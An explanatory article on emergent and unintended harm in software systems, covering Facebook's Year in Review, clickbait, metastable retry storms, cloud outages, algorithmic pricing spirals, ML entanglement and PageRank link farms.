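# Emergent and unintended harm in large software systems: search ranking and recommendation engines

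## What emergent behaviour and unintended harm mean

Large software systems sometimes cause unintended harm, meaning harm that nobody aimed at. Harm is emergent when it comes from the way a system's parts act together and would have been hard to predict by studying the parts one at a time. Many of the best-known examples come from search engines and social-media feeds, because these systems combine a lot of code with the behaviour of a lot of people.

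A small case from Facebook shows the first kind of harm without much of the second. In December 2014, its "Year in Review" app offered users an album of their past year. According to PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014), the app chose posts by engagement, meaning recorded actions such as likes and comments. The web designer Eric Meyer had lost his six-year-old daughter Rebecca that June and had avoided making an album. On 24 December, an advertisement for the app appeared in his feed anyway, showing Rebecca's photograph, a party background and the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) attributed the incident to "code that works in the overwhelming majority of cases".

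The software found a popular picture, set it in a cheerful frame and put it where its owner would see it, without any malfunction. But a picture can get likes because it is hilarious or because it is heartbreaking, and Meyer pointed out that it is hard for a program to distinguish the two. MPR News reported in *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014) that the app's product manager, Jonathan Gheller, apologised.

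### Ranking, objectives and proxies

Year in Review was a small ranking system. A ranking system is software that scores items and shows them in order of score, as a search engine does with web pages. A recommender system, such as the one behind YouTube's column of suggested videos, is a ranking system that picks items for a particular user, usually based on records of past behaviour.

The objective of such a system is the quantity its designers build or train it to increase. Designers often care about something a computer cannot record, such as whether a viewer is interested, so they use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what they want. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) describes a system that had been suggesting videos by the number of clicks they received. The company compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had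 briefly flipped to its channel, and it moved towards using time watched instead. Time watched is probably a closer proxy for interest, but it is still imperfect, since a person can watch for an hour and regret it.

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the input it later receives. Suppose a site shows a video to more people because many have clicked on it. More people can then click on it, and their clicks lead the site to show it to even more people. Programmers don't have to write this loop into the code, because part of it depends on what users do.

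### Weak and strong emergence

Most writers on software failures use "emergent" to mean behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from its parts taken separately. In the loosest definition, given by Fromm in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, a property of a system is emergent if none of its fundamental elements has it. That definition is too broad to be of much use here because, as Fromm accepts, it covers the function of any working program.

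In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives "hard to predict" a precise meaning. He starts with a system made of small parts, each in some state, and a rule that fixes how those states change from one moment to the next. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing what happens. The external conditions are the starting state and, in an open system, whatever enters from outside.

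His main illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. Some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" of five cells moves one cell diagonally every four steps until something gets in its way. The "R pentomino", also five cells, throws off gliders and leaves debris. Although these simple rules determine every step, the only known way to find out whether the pattern grows forever is to run it. Runs show that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

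Bedau means "only by simulation" strictly. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. Nobody could show that this is true of a commercial ranking system with millions of lines of code. But Bedau also mentions looser versions of his definition. One covers features that could be derived without simulation, though only in more steps than any human could grasp. This practical version is the one that matters for software, because engineers have to run the whole system to find out what it will do.

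A feed is harder to simulate than the Game of Life because it is an open system. Its external conditions include what people post and click on, which depends partly on what the feed has already shown them. An exact copy of the code on a laboratory machine would lack those posts and clicks, so it would not reproduce the feed's behaviour.

Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. Bedau takes his version from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, who holds that an emergent property depends on the parts but also has its own causal power over them, which does not come from their combined activity. Bedau finds this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and sees little sign that any working science uses it. Explaining software failures does not require it either. Instructions and inputs determine what a program does, so an investigator with complete enough records could replay a failure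 and explain it without a new causal power. Users' minds are part of the wider system, and some philosophers suspect strong emergence there, but knowing that people click on a lurid headline is enough to explain why it spreads. A harm that is emergent in the weak sense therefore has ordinary causes, which are easier to trace afterwards than to foresee.

### Emergent, or only unexpected?

Engineers had already described troublesome emergent behaviour in factory control systems before 2006, when the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul published *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Mogul argued that unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common as software grew more complex, interconnected and geographically spread out, and that engineers lacked the tools to anticipate or diagnose it. He reported no experiments, but called for researchers to classify emergent misbehaviour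 and its typical causes, and then to develop methods of detecting, predicting, reducing and testing for it.

His examples came from inside and outside computing. One was London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000 because walkers adjusted their steps to its slight movement and so added to it. Another was the Ethernet capture effect. When two computers on a shared cable transmit at once, each waits a random time and tries again, and the range of possible waits doubles with every failure. The computer that gets through goes back to short waits while the other keeps its long ones, so the other tends to lose the next contest as well. One computer can therefore dominate the cable even though both follow a rule meant to share it fairly. Retry storms, in which clients repeat failed requests until they swamp a struggling service, are similar.

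Not everyone agreed that this was a separate subject. In a graduate seminar at Brown University, Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, objected that ants and drivers act without a view of the whole, whereas the person who writes software generally has one. On this argument, an architect who fails to predict what the system does has simply built a buggy system. His classmate James Tavares added that the category would shrink as programmers learned from each failure. Gomez's objection is fair for a program that one person can understand in full, but weaker for a system that thousands of people have built over a decade, which may have no architect with the view of the whole that he assumes. Part of the behaviour of a feed or a search engine also comes from outsiders who never worked for the company.

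John Rushby, who works on safety-critical software at SRI International, shared this doubt. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected and answers "probably the latter", though he allows that in complicated settings it may help to treat them as a separate kind. Traffic jams looked emergent until somebody added to the model that fast cars stuck behind slow ones must brake. Rushby thinks the word "emergent" mostly reflects the weakness of current theories. He disagrees with Bedau, who treats weak emergence as a fact about which derivations exist, regardless of what anyone knows.

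Rushby then describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified its components. The first is an unanticipated requirement. The engineers list properties P, Q and R, prove that the system has them all, and never think of property S. They may have missed S because it can't be expressed in the terms used to describe the components. For example, the terms that describe a car's brakes and steering don't include "collision". Year in Review failed in this way. The requirement "do not present a death as a celebration" is not a statement about like counts or picture frames, and a test of either would have passed.

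The second is an unanticipated interaction. Engineers show that components A and B together deliver property P (in Rushby's notation, A‖B ⊢ P), and that A and C together deliver Q (A‖C ⊢ Q). When all three run, some behaviour of C disrupts the interaction between A and B, and P fails (A‖B‖C ⊬ P), even though each component still meets its specification. Rushby notes that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

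Some of these interactions do not appear in any design document. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues describe "hidden channels", flows of information that the sender is unaware of and the designers never modelled. Often one system changes a shared environment and another later senses the change, so the two influence each other without exchanging a message.

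### Why people fail to foresee consequences

Rushby traces all emergent misbehaviour to ignorance. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, writing in 1936 about purposeful action in general, thought ignorance was only one of five sources of unanticipated consequences. The second was error, typically the assumption that what worked before will work again. The third was the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider later ones. The fourth was basic values, which can make an action seem so plainly right that people do not examine its consequences. The fifth was the self-defeating prediction, where people hear a forecast and change what they do, so it no longer holds.

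Merton's list matters for software because only the first source is a lack of knowledge. A team under pressure to raise clicks this quarter may have all the facts it needs to predict the harm but never consider them together.

His fifth source is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart’s Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes the usual one-sentence version, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), describes the general pattern as optimizing a metric until improving it further does no good or does damage.

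Clickbait is the standard example from social media. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) explains that headlines which withheld information got many clicks, and that the feed showed posts with many clicks to more people and ranked them higher. Yet when Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read on. Clicks no longer reflected what readers wanted, and the ranking gave publishers a reason to write more of these headlines. Facebook responded by demoting posts that people clicked on and quickly left. Its *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) reported that this had helped, but that publishers were still relying on such headlines.

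### Four cases of foresight

Calling a harm "unintended" leaves out how much of it anyone foresaw, which matters a great deal in judging it. Merton's article spoke of "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers often used "unintended" as if it meant the same, and so overlooked harms that people foresee and do not want, but accept. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug despite its known side effects. It helps to distinguish four cases.

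| Case | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Somebody aimed at the harm | An operator buries a rival's site in the search results to take its customers (imagined) |
| Foreseen and accepted | Nobody aimed at it, but somebody expected it and went ahead | A team knows that its ranking spreads misleading headlines and keeps it for the clicks (imagined) |
| Foreseeable but not foreseen | Nobody expected it, but people in that position could have, with reasonable effort | Year in Review and the bereaved father |
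| Not foreseeable | No reasonable effort at the time would have revealed it | A failure that depends on an interaction no available test or analysis could have exposed |

Year in Review's place in the table is open to argument. One commenter on Meyer's post, who had lost family members himself, wrote that he would never have thought of the problem if he had been one of the developers. Another proposed a filter that looked for words such as "sorry" and "condolences" in a tenth of the comments, and estimated that an intern could build it in a day. Meyer suggested the even simpler remedies of leaving the picture out until the user agreed to see it and asking before showing a preview. Neither of his remedies requires software that can recognise grief, which seems enough to call the harm foreseeable.

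Whether a harm was predictable depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have predicted that this father would see this photograph on Christmas Eve, but on a service with more than a billion members, it was close to certain that some bereaved user would see a dead relative in a party frame. With weak emergence, the claim that "nobody could have predicted this" is often true of the particular outcome but false of the general type. People can also misjudge the scale of a harm. *Modeling and Analysis*, a set of engineering slides (Muller, 2025), distinguishes effects that designers foresaw but underestimated. If a team expected a handful of complaints and got a million, that effect belongs in this category.

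A harm's place in the table can also change as people learn more about it. Once Facebook learned from its surveys that clickbait annoyed readers, it could no longer call that annoyance unforeseen. If it had then left the ranking alone, the annoyance would have become a harm that it knew about and accepted.

"No single engineer foresaw it" and "the organisation did not know" are different claims, and neither implies the other. Suppose one engineer knows that an app picks photographs by likes, a designer knows that every frame is festive, and a support worker knows that bereaved users write in each December. None of them foresees the harm, but the organisation has every fact needed to foresee it, and it matters whether putting those facts together was anybody's job. Now suppose one engineer does foresee the harm and says so in a message that no manager reads. The first claim is then false,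 though the managers may still sincerely say that the organisation did not know. An investigator can check the first claim by finding out what particular people thought, and the second by examining complaints, test results and reporting lines, and whether anyone had arranged for bad news to reach the people who could act on it. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands.

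## How components that each work correctly can fail together

Messages between computers sometimes get lost, so in most online services, a program that gets no answer within a set time sends its request again. Servers commonly answer requests in the order they arrive. Both rules are sensible, but together they can produce a retry storm that keeps a service down for hours. Retry storms are the standard example of a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after its trigger is gone.

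### A retry storm, step by step

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a small simulation of a metastable failure in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. The server can handle 35 requests per time step, and users normally send 30. A second component, the retrier, forwards these requests to the server, keeps a list of those still unanswered, and resends each one every four steps until it is answered. At the normal load, no request waits long enough to be resent.

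The simulation recovered from one surge in demand and collapsed after another. Some arithmetic shows why the length of a surge matters. Suppose, for illustration, that demand doubles to 60 requests per step, and ignore the time that messages take to travel. The queue grows by 25 requests per step. After three steps it holds 75, and the last of them will wait a little over two steps. The retrier resends nothing because the wait is shorter than four steps. When demand falls back to 30, the queue shrinks by five requests per step and is empty 15 steps later. During those 15 steps, the server answers 35 requests per step instead of the usual 30.

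Now suppose the surge lasts eight steps. The queue reaches 200, almost six steps of work, and the retrier starts resending requests that are still in line. Demand returns to 30, but each new request also waits more than four steps, so the server receives it at least twice. The server can handle 35 items per step but now receives 60, as many as during the surge. The queue keeps growing, waits pass eight steps, and the retrier sends third copies. Each copy takes the server as much work as the original, even if it has already answered the original. When every request arrives twice, only about half the server's work is useful, and that share falls as the queue lengthens.

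Farahbakhsh and colleagues set the retrier's safe limit at 20 pending requests, which is (35 − 30) × 4. If the timers expire at evenly spaced times, a quarter of the pending requests are resent in each step, so 20 pending requests produce five resends per step and use all the spare capacity. The limit is cautious, since the three-step surge exceeded it without lasting damage because the server reached every request before its timer expired.

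Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that changing the order of service is better than the usual emergency response of turning users away until the queue clears. The server keeps new requests and resends in separate queues and serves the new requests first. After the eight-step surge, 200 original requests are waiting and 30 more arrive per step. A server that handles 35 originals per step empties that queue in 40 steps. By then it has answered every request, so the retrier has nothing to resend. The storm ends even though the server is no faster and users send as much as before. Exponential backoff, where the retrier waits longer after each failed attempt, also works but delays some answers.

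Limiting the number of resends may not be enough to ensure recovery. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that a system is certain to recover if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the failure can multiply work. If each request can be resent at most twice, that factor is three. A server with a capacity of 35 requests per step is therefore guaranteed to recover only if its normal load is below about 12, and the normal load here is 30.

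A shorter queue can allow a server to recover from a surge in requests. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests per second. The normal load was 5 requests per second, rising to 15 during a ten-minute surge, and clients timed out after five seconds. The server never recovered when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, so clients time out and send their requests again long before the server reaches them. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, which is within the time-out.

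### From overload to metastable faults

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced metastable failures as a general category. Engineers already knew many instances by names such as "death spiral" and "persistent congestion". Brooker (2021) mostly admired the paper but objected that it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems.

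In Bronson and colleagues' account, a vulnerable system handles its normal load but has too little spare capacity. A trigger overloads it, and a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Operators often choose to run vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests per second go to the database.

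Huang and colleagues extended this account by distinguishing effects that increase load, such as resends, from effects that reduce capacity. At Twitter, they found a loop that reduced capacity. Long queues filled the computers' memory, and the routine that frees unused memory then took processor time away from answering requests, so the queues grew longer.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues think this approach describes the symptoms and misses the cause. They start from the metastable fault, a weakness in how components fit together that exists before anything goes wrong. They give each component a number, *f*, for its distance from a good state. The component's own actions never increase *f*. For the server, *f* = max(0, *Q* − 35), where *Q* is the number of items in the queue. For the retrier, *f* = max(0, *P* − 20), where *P* is the number of pending requests. Both components are stabilising,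 which means *f* falls to zero and stays there as long as their surroundings behave well enough. The server needs fewer than 35 items to arrive per step, and the retrier needs useful answers to arrive faster than new requests.

Components that each work correctly can fail together because each is part of the others' environment. A metastable fault is a cycle of stabilising components in which each has some action that can push the next one away from its good state, or fail to bring it closer. For example, a retrier's resends lengthen the server's queue, and the server's answers to old copies do not shorten the retrier's list of pending requests. The definition excludes designs whose components could not settle down together even in favourable conditions.

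A system can have a metastable fault for years without failing. Failure also requires a shock and an order of events that keeps favouring the harmful actions over the helpful ones, so changing the order of service can cure it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, a metastable failure cannot happen without a metastable fault. A year earlier, in *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) proved the weaker result that metastability requires a feedback cycle. Even a harmless queue has a feedback cycle, since its length now depends on its length a moment ago. The newer definition includes only cycles in which every link can do damage.

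It also fits failures that don't look like a steady overload. In one, at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, a manager program kept a minimum number of servers awake. When a server missed its regular "heartbeat" message, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the rest were so busy that they missed heartbeats, and the manager put them to sleep too. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the load fell on even fewer machines, and those that woke were soon overloaded. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the pending wake-ups have taken effect, and proved that it recovers. Their proof covers a simplified model, and they call the method a modest first step towards production software.

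The two accounts are more alike than the comparison with fever and virus suggests. Huang and colleagues also blame a feedback loop rather than a bug or a broken machine, and overload was still part of the loop at the gaming platform, though the visible symptom differed. The newer account's main advantage is that engineers can look for faults before an outage by examining pairs of components. They can still only find interactions they have thought to include. In another incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe, an air-conditioning failure made a processor overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. A load balancer, the program that distributes work, treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Temperature was a hidden channel, in Kopetz and colleagues' sense, between two programs that exchanged no messages about it.

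### Evidence from real outages

To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues reviewed more than 600 public incident reports, according to Huang's talk on the study (2022). They identified 21 metastable failures and added the case from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. The following shares refer to the public cases, some of which had more than one trigger.

| Finding | Share of incidents |
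|---|---|
| Engineer error among the triggers, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug | about 45% |
| Load spike among the triggers | about 35% |
| More than one trigger | 45% |
| Resends sustained the failure | more than 50% |
| Engineers reduced load directly in order to recover | more than 55% |

Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted over three days. The sample was small, and companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents. The reports were also often vague, and Huang and colleagues had to judge which failures qualified. The survey therefore can't show how common metastable failures are among all software failures, but it gives better evidence that they matter among the worst ones, since they caused at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, over a decade. *Formal Analysis of Metastable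 Failures in Software Systems* (2025) likewise describes metastability as rare overall but surprisingly common in widely reported cloud outages.

Huang and colleagues also reproduced these failures in experiments. They ran a database on three machines, with about 6,200 successful requests per second, a three-second time-out and up to four resends. They then cut the main machine's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. Attempted requests rose to around 20,000 per second, successful ones fell to about 600, and the database never recovered. In separate runs, it did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds, when the cut was 78%, and when the normal load was about 30% lower. Testing only the nine-second cut would therefore not have revealed that a slightly longer one could cause a lasting collapse.

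AWS had another such failure in October 2025, triggered by a different kind of interaction. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) explains that three independent copies of a program maintained the internet address records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. Before starting, each copy checked that its plan for the records was newer than the one in use. One copy then ran unusually slowly. By the time it wrote its plan, another copy had applied a newer one, so the old plan replaced the new. The faster copy then deleted the old plan during its routine clean-up, which left the main record empty. AWS calls this a latent defect, so arguably not every part worked correctly. But the defect lay in the timing between the copies, which AWS had made independent to make the service more resilient.

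Engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m. The program that manages AWS's rental servers then had to renew its "lease", a kind of registration, with each physical machine. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before they finished, and each time-out added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the program's hosts, and the program renewed the last leases at 5:28 a.m., three hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

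Treating the component that shows the symptoms often doesn't solve the problem. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* describes network traffic that crowded onto one link while parallel links stood idle. For two years, engineers tried to solve the problem at the network switches. This approach stopped working as the company's systems grew, and draining the overloaded link often just moved the overload to another one.

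### Two booksellers and a book about flies

Different companies' programs can also destabilise each other. In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a pattern found by watching the prices for about a week. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

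One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

which is a rise of almost 27% a day. At that rate a price doubles about every three days. Eight rounds took it from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded early on to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath had noticed the problem. Had both programs kept the same rules after that, they would have passed $23.7 million again in 51 days.

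Each rule makes sense alone. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent is an ordinary way to be the cheapest. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it would have needed to charge more than profnath. Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have set its price once and stopped. Prices grew exponentially because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, whereas a product below 1 would have made them shrink towards zero.

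This is a simpler problem than a retry storm because it needed no surge to start. No price above zero could satisfy both rules at once, so the two programs were incompatible from the start by Farahbakhsh and colleagues' definition. Either seller could have prevented the spiral by setting an upper limit on its price. The spiral seems to have done little harm, except to any buyer who wanted a new copy.

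A much costlier case occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. The joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. A five-second halt in futures trading broke this cycle. US prosecutors later said, however, that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash with orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such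 orders.

### Entanglement in machine-learning systems

Ranking and recommender systems rely heavily on machine learning, in which a program, called a model, learns from data how much weight to give each input. This creates a less visible kind of interaction, which *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls entanglement. If engineers change one input, the model may use all the others differently. The paper calls this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and also applies it to training settings and the choice of data.

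Suppose a feed estimates a user's interest in a post from two signals. Each signal equals the true interest plus its own random error, and the interest and both errors vary by the same amount. The most accurate weighted sum gives each signal a weight of 1/3. Engineers then improve the first signal so that its typical error halves. After retraining, its weight rises to 2/3, and the second signal's weight falls to 1/6 even though that signal hasn't changed. If a different team maintains the second signal, that team's earlier measurements of its contribution are now wrong.

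Fixing one model can also cause errors in another that uses its output. For example, one team's model might score every video two points too low, and a second team might train its own model to add the two points back. If the first team then fixes its error, the final scores will be two points too high until the second team retrains its model. Sculley and colleagues warned that chains of such corrections can reach a point where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

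A more accurate model can make the models that depend on it less accurate, even after those models are retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. A new model can make fewer or smaller errors on average but more of the particular errors that matter to the next model, so a team can correctly show that its model has improved and still make the product worse.

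## How PageRank works, and how websites adapted to it

The failures described so far came mostly from programs that followed fixed rules. Search engines face a further problem, because website owners can study a ranking and change their sites to rank higher. PageRank, Google's original measure of a web page's importance, is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show how this works.

Google began as a research prototype at Stanford University. In *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, Brin and Page (1998) complained that keyword-matching engines returned too many poor results, and that some advertisers tried to mislead the engines. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. Brin and Page's remedy was to treat links between web pages rather like citations between academic papers. A link counts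 for more if it comes from an important page, and for less if that page has many other links.

### The formula and the random surfer

The score of a page *p* is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q),

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. *N* is the total number of pages, and L(q) is the number of links on page *q*. The damping factor *d* is a number between 0 and 1, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and 85% of each share gets through. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1, so the average score is 1/N.

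The formula describes a "random surfer" who starts on a random page. At each step, the surfer has an 85% chance of following a random link on the current page and a 15% chance of jumping to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. The term (1 − d)/N is the chance of arriving by a jump, and the rest is the chance of arriving through a link.

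Brin and Page made two errors in describing the formula, neither of which changes the order in which pages rank. They wrote the first term as 1 − *d* instead of (1 − *d*)/*N*, so the scores add up to *N*, not to 1 as they stated. They also described *d* as the chance that the surfer gets bored, but in their formula it is the chance that the surfer keeps following links.

The jumps keep score from getting trapped among pages that link only to each other. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), a companion paper, describes two such pages, with a third page linking to one of them. Without jumps, score would flow into the pair and never leave. But the jumps also give every page, however worthless, a minimum score of (1 − d)/N, so pages are "valued simply because they exist", as the paper puts it.

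A web of three pages is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With d = 0.85, the first term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, so

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2 + 0.85 × PR(B).

Substituting the second equation into the third gives PR(C) = 0.0925 + 0.78625 × PR(A). Substituting that into the first gives PR(A) = 0.128625 + 0.6683125 × PR(A), so PR(A) ≈ 0.388, PR(B) ≈ 0.215 and PR(C) ≈ 0.397. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as much because C links only to A, while A splits its score between B and C. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* uses the same three pages to illustrate the version without jumps, where the scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

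For millions of pages, a computer gives each page a starting score and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle, because nobody could solve the equations directly at that scale. On a database of 322 million links, the scores took about 52 rounds to settle.

### How a link farm works

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise another page's score. Suppose no other site links to a shop's home page. The owner creates *k* new pages, each containing nothing but a link to the home page, and links the home page to all of them. Let *x* be the score of the home page and *y* the score of each new page. Then

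x = (1 − d)/N + d × k × y

y = (1 − d)/N + d × x/k,

because each new page passes on its score through one link, while the home page splits its own among *k* links. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d)/N + dk(1 − d)/N + d²x,

which rearranges to x(1 − d²) = (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N. Since 1 − d² = (1 − d)(1 + d), dividing both sides by it leaves

x = (1 + dk) / (N(1 + d)).

With d = 0.85 and k = 100, the score is 86/(1.85*N*) ≈ 46.5/*N*, or about 46 times the average page's score. Each extra page adds a little under half the average score.

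The farm doesn't create any score beyond the minimum that every page receives. Its 101 pages together have a score of 101/N, the same as 101 average pages, and the links concentrate it on the home page. If the home page linked only to outside sites that never led back to the farm, its score would fall to 12.9 times the average.

In *Inside PageRank*, Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli proved more generally that in a group of pages cut off from the rest of the web, one page can score at most 1 + dk times the average, where *k* is the number of other pages. For a group of 101 pages, the limit is 86 times the average, reached only when every link in the group, including the target's own, points at the target. They also proved that if every promoting page links to the target, the target's score grows at least in proportion to the number of promoting pages, whatever other links those pages have. A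 search engine could easily spot a hundred pages that link only to one target, but adding links among the pages disguises the pattern, so Bianchini and colleagues thought such farms would be very hard to detect.

Even so, 46 times the average was low compared with famous sites. In a calculation from July 1996, Yahoo's home page scored about 6,562 times the average. An isolated farm would have needed roughly 14,300 pages to match it. But a program can produce that many pages quickly, and a shop selling glasses only has to outrank other glasses shops.

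### What the 1998 papers claimed

PageRank's inventors foresaw manipulation in general from the start, although nobody could have listed the particular tricks. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* points out that a simple program can create huge numbers of pages and so inflate citation counts. It adds that "any evaluation strategy which counts replicable features of web pages is prone to manipulation", which is close to Goodhart's law.

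Both papers also make strong claims about resistance to manipulation, but only for a variant of PageRank. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, the bored surfer in this variant always returns to one chosen page, such as the user's own home page, and the paper describes the resulting "personalized" scores as "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". Brin and Page wrote that adding the jump term to only one page or a group of pages can make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

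If random jumps never land on the farm, the (1 − d)/N terms disappear from its equations, leaving x = d²x, so *x* must be zero, even for a farm of a million empty pages. If one outside link brings in a score of *r*, links within the farm can raise it to at most r/(1 − d²), or about 3.6 times *r* when d = 0.85, however many pages the farm has.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose where the surfer returns, and the ranking then reflects that choice. Most of the experiments in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* used the ordinary version, in which the surfer could jump to any page. In that version, copyright notices and heavily interlinked mailing-list archives scored too highly, even though their links weren't meant to raise their rank.

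"The PageRank Citation Ranking" says that companies could buy links on important sites, but describes this as "well under control since it costs money". That was too optimistic, because companies came to treat paying for links as a normal business expense. Google now has detailed rules against it.

### Google bombs and nofollow

Google also used the words in a link. Most search engines credited those words only to the page containing the link, but Brin and Page also credited them to the page it pointed to, because other people often describe a page better than its owner does. This also let Google find images and other files that contain no text. But it let outsiders attach words to a page without its owner's agreement. In a Google bomb, many people link to the same page using the same phrase so that it ranks highly for that phrase. In the best-known example, from 2003, bloggers linked the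 words "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush's official biography.

Anybody could also try to raise a page's rank by posting links to it in the comments on other people's blogs. In 2005, Google and other search engines introduced "nofollow", a label that a site can add to a link's code to ask them to give the link no weight. This lets the site link to a page without endorsing it. The label works only if the site carrying the link adds it, so it does little against someone who controls both that site and the one it links to.

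### Did angry customers raise a shop's rank?

In late November 2010, the *New York Times* reported on DecorMyEyes, an online glasses shop whose owner, Vitaly Borker, was rude to customers and harassed them by email and telephone. Borker said that the resulting complaints brought in sales by pushing the shop up Google's results. According to Danny Sullivan's *Google's "Gold Standard" Search Results Take Big Hit*, in Search Engine Land, Borker had once paid a search-optimisation company to write nice things about the shop. Then he lost patience with customers and noticed that his position in some Google searches seemed to improve. If he was right, Google's ranking was rewarding him for mistreating people, because a link counted as a vote whether the person who made it was pleased or furious.

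Google disagreed. In *Being bad to your customers is bad for business* (2010), Amit Singhal, a senior engineer there, wrote that the shop "wasn't really ranking because of links from customer complaint websites", many of which used nofollow. Some of the shop's most reputable links came from mainstream news sites, including the *New York Times* itself and Bloomberg.

An independent check mostly supported him. According to Search Engine Land's *No, You Can't Rank Well Just By Cultivating Terrible Reviews*, more than 14,000 links pointed to the shop's site. Many came from automatically generated spam pages, and others looked paid for. A *New York Times* blog about American football had linked to one of its pages on sunglasses. Several complaint sites named the shop without linking to it, and another, Get Satisfaction, used nofollow links. Sullivan later found one Get Satisfaction page that passed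 on some credit, but only once, and further complaints added nothing.

Borker was therefore probably wrong about the complaints, and ordinary link spam better explains his rank. His broader idea that notoriety helped his business had slightly more support, because at least one of his links from reputable sites came from a dispute. It was in a Bloomberg article about a lawsuit against the company behind the shop.

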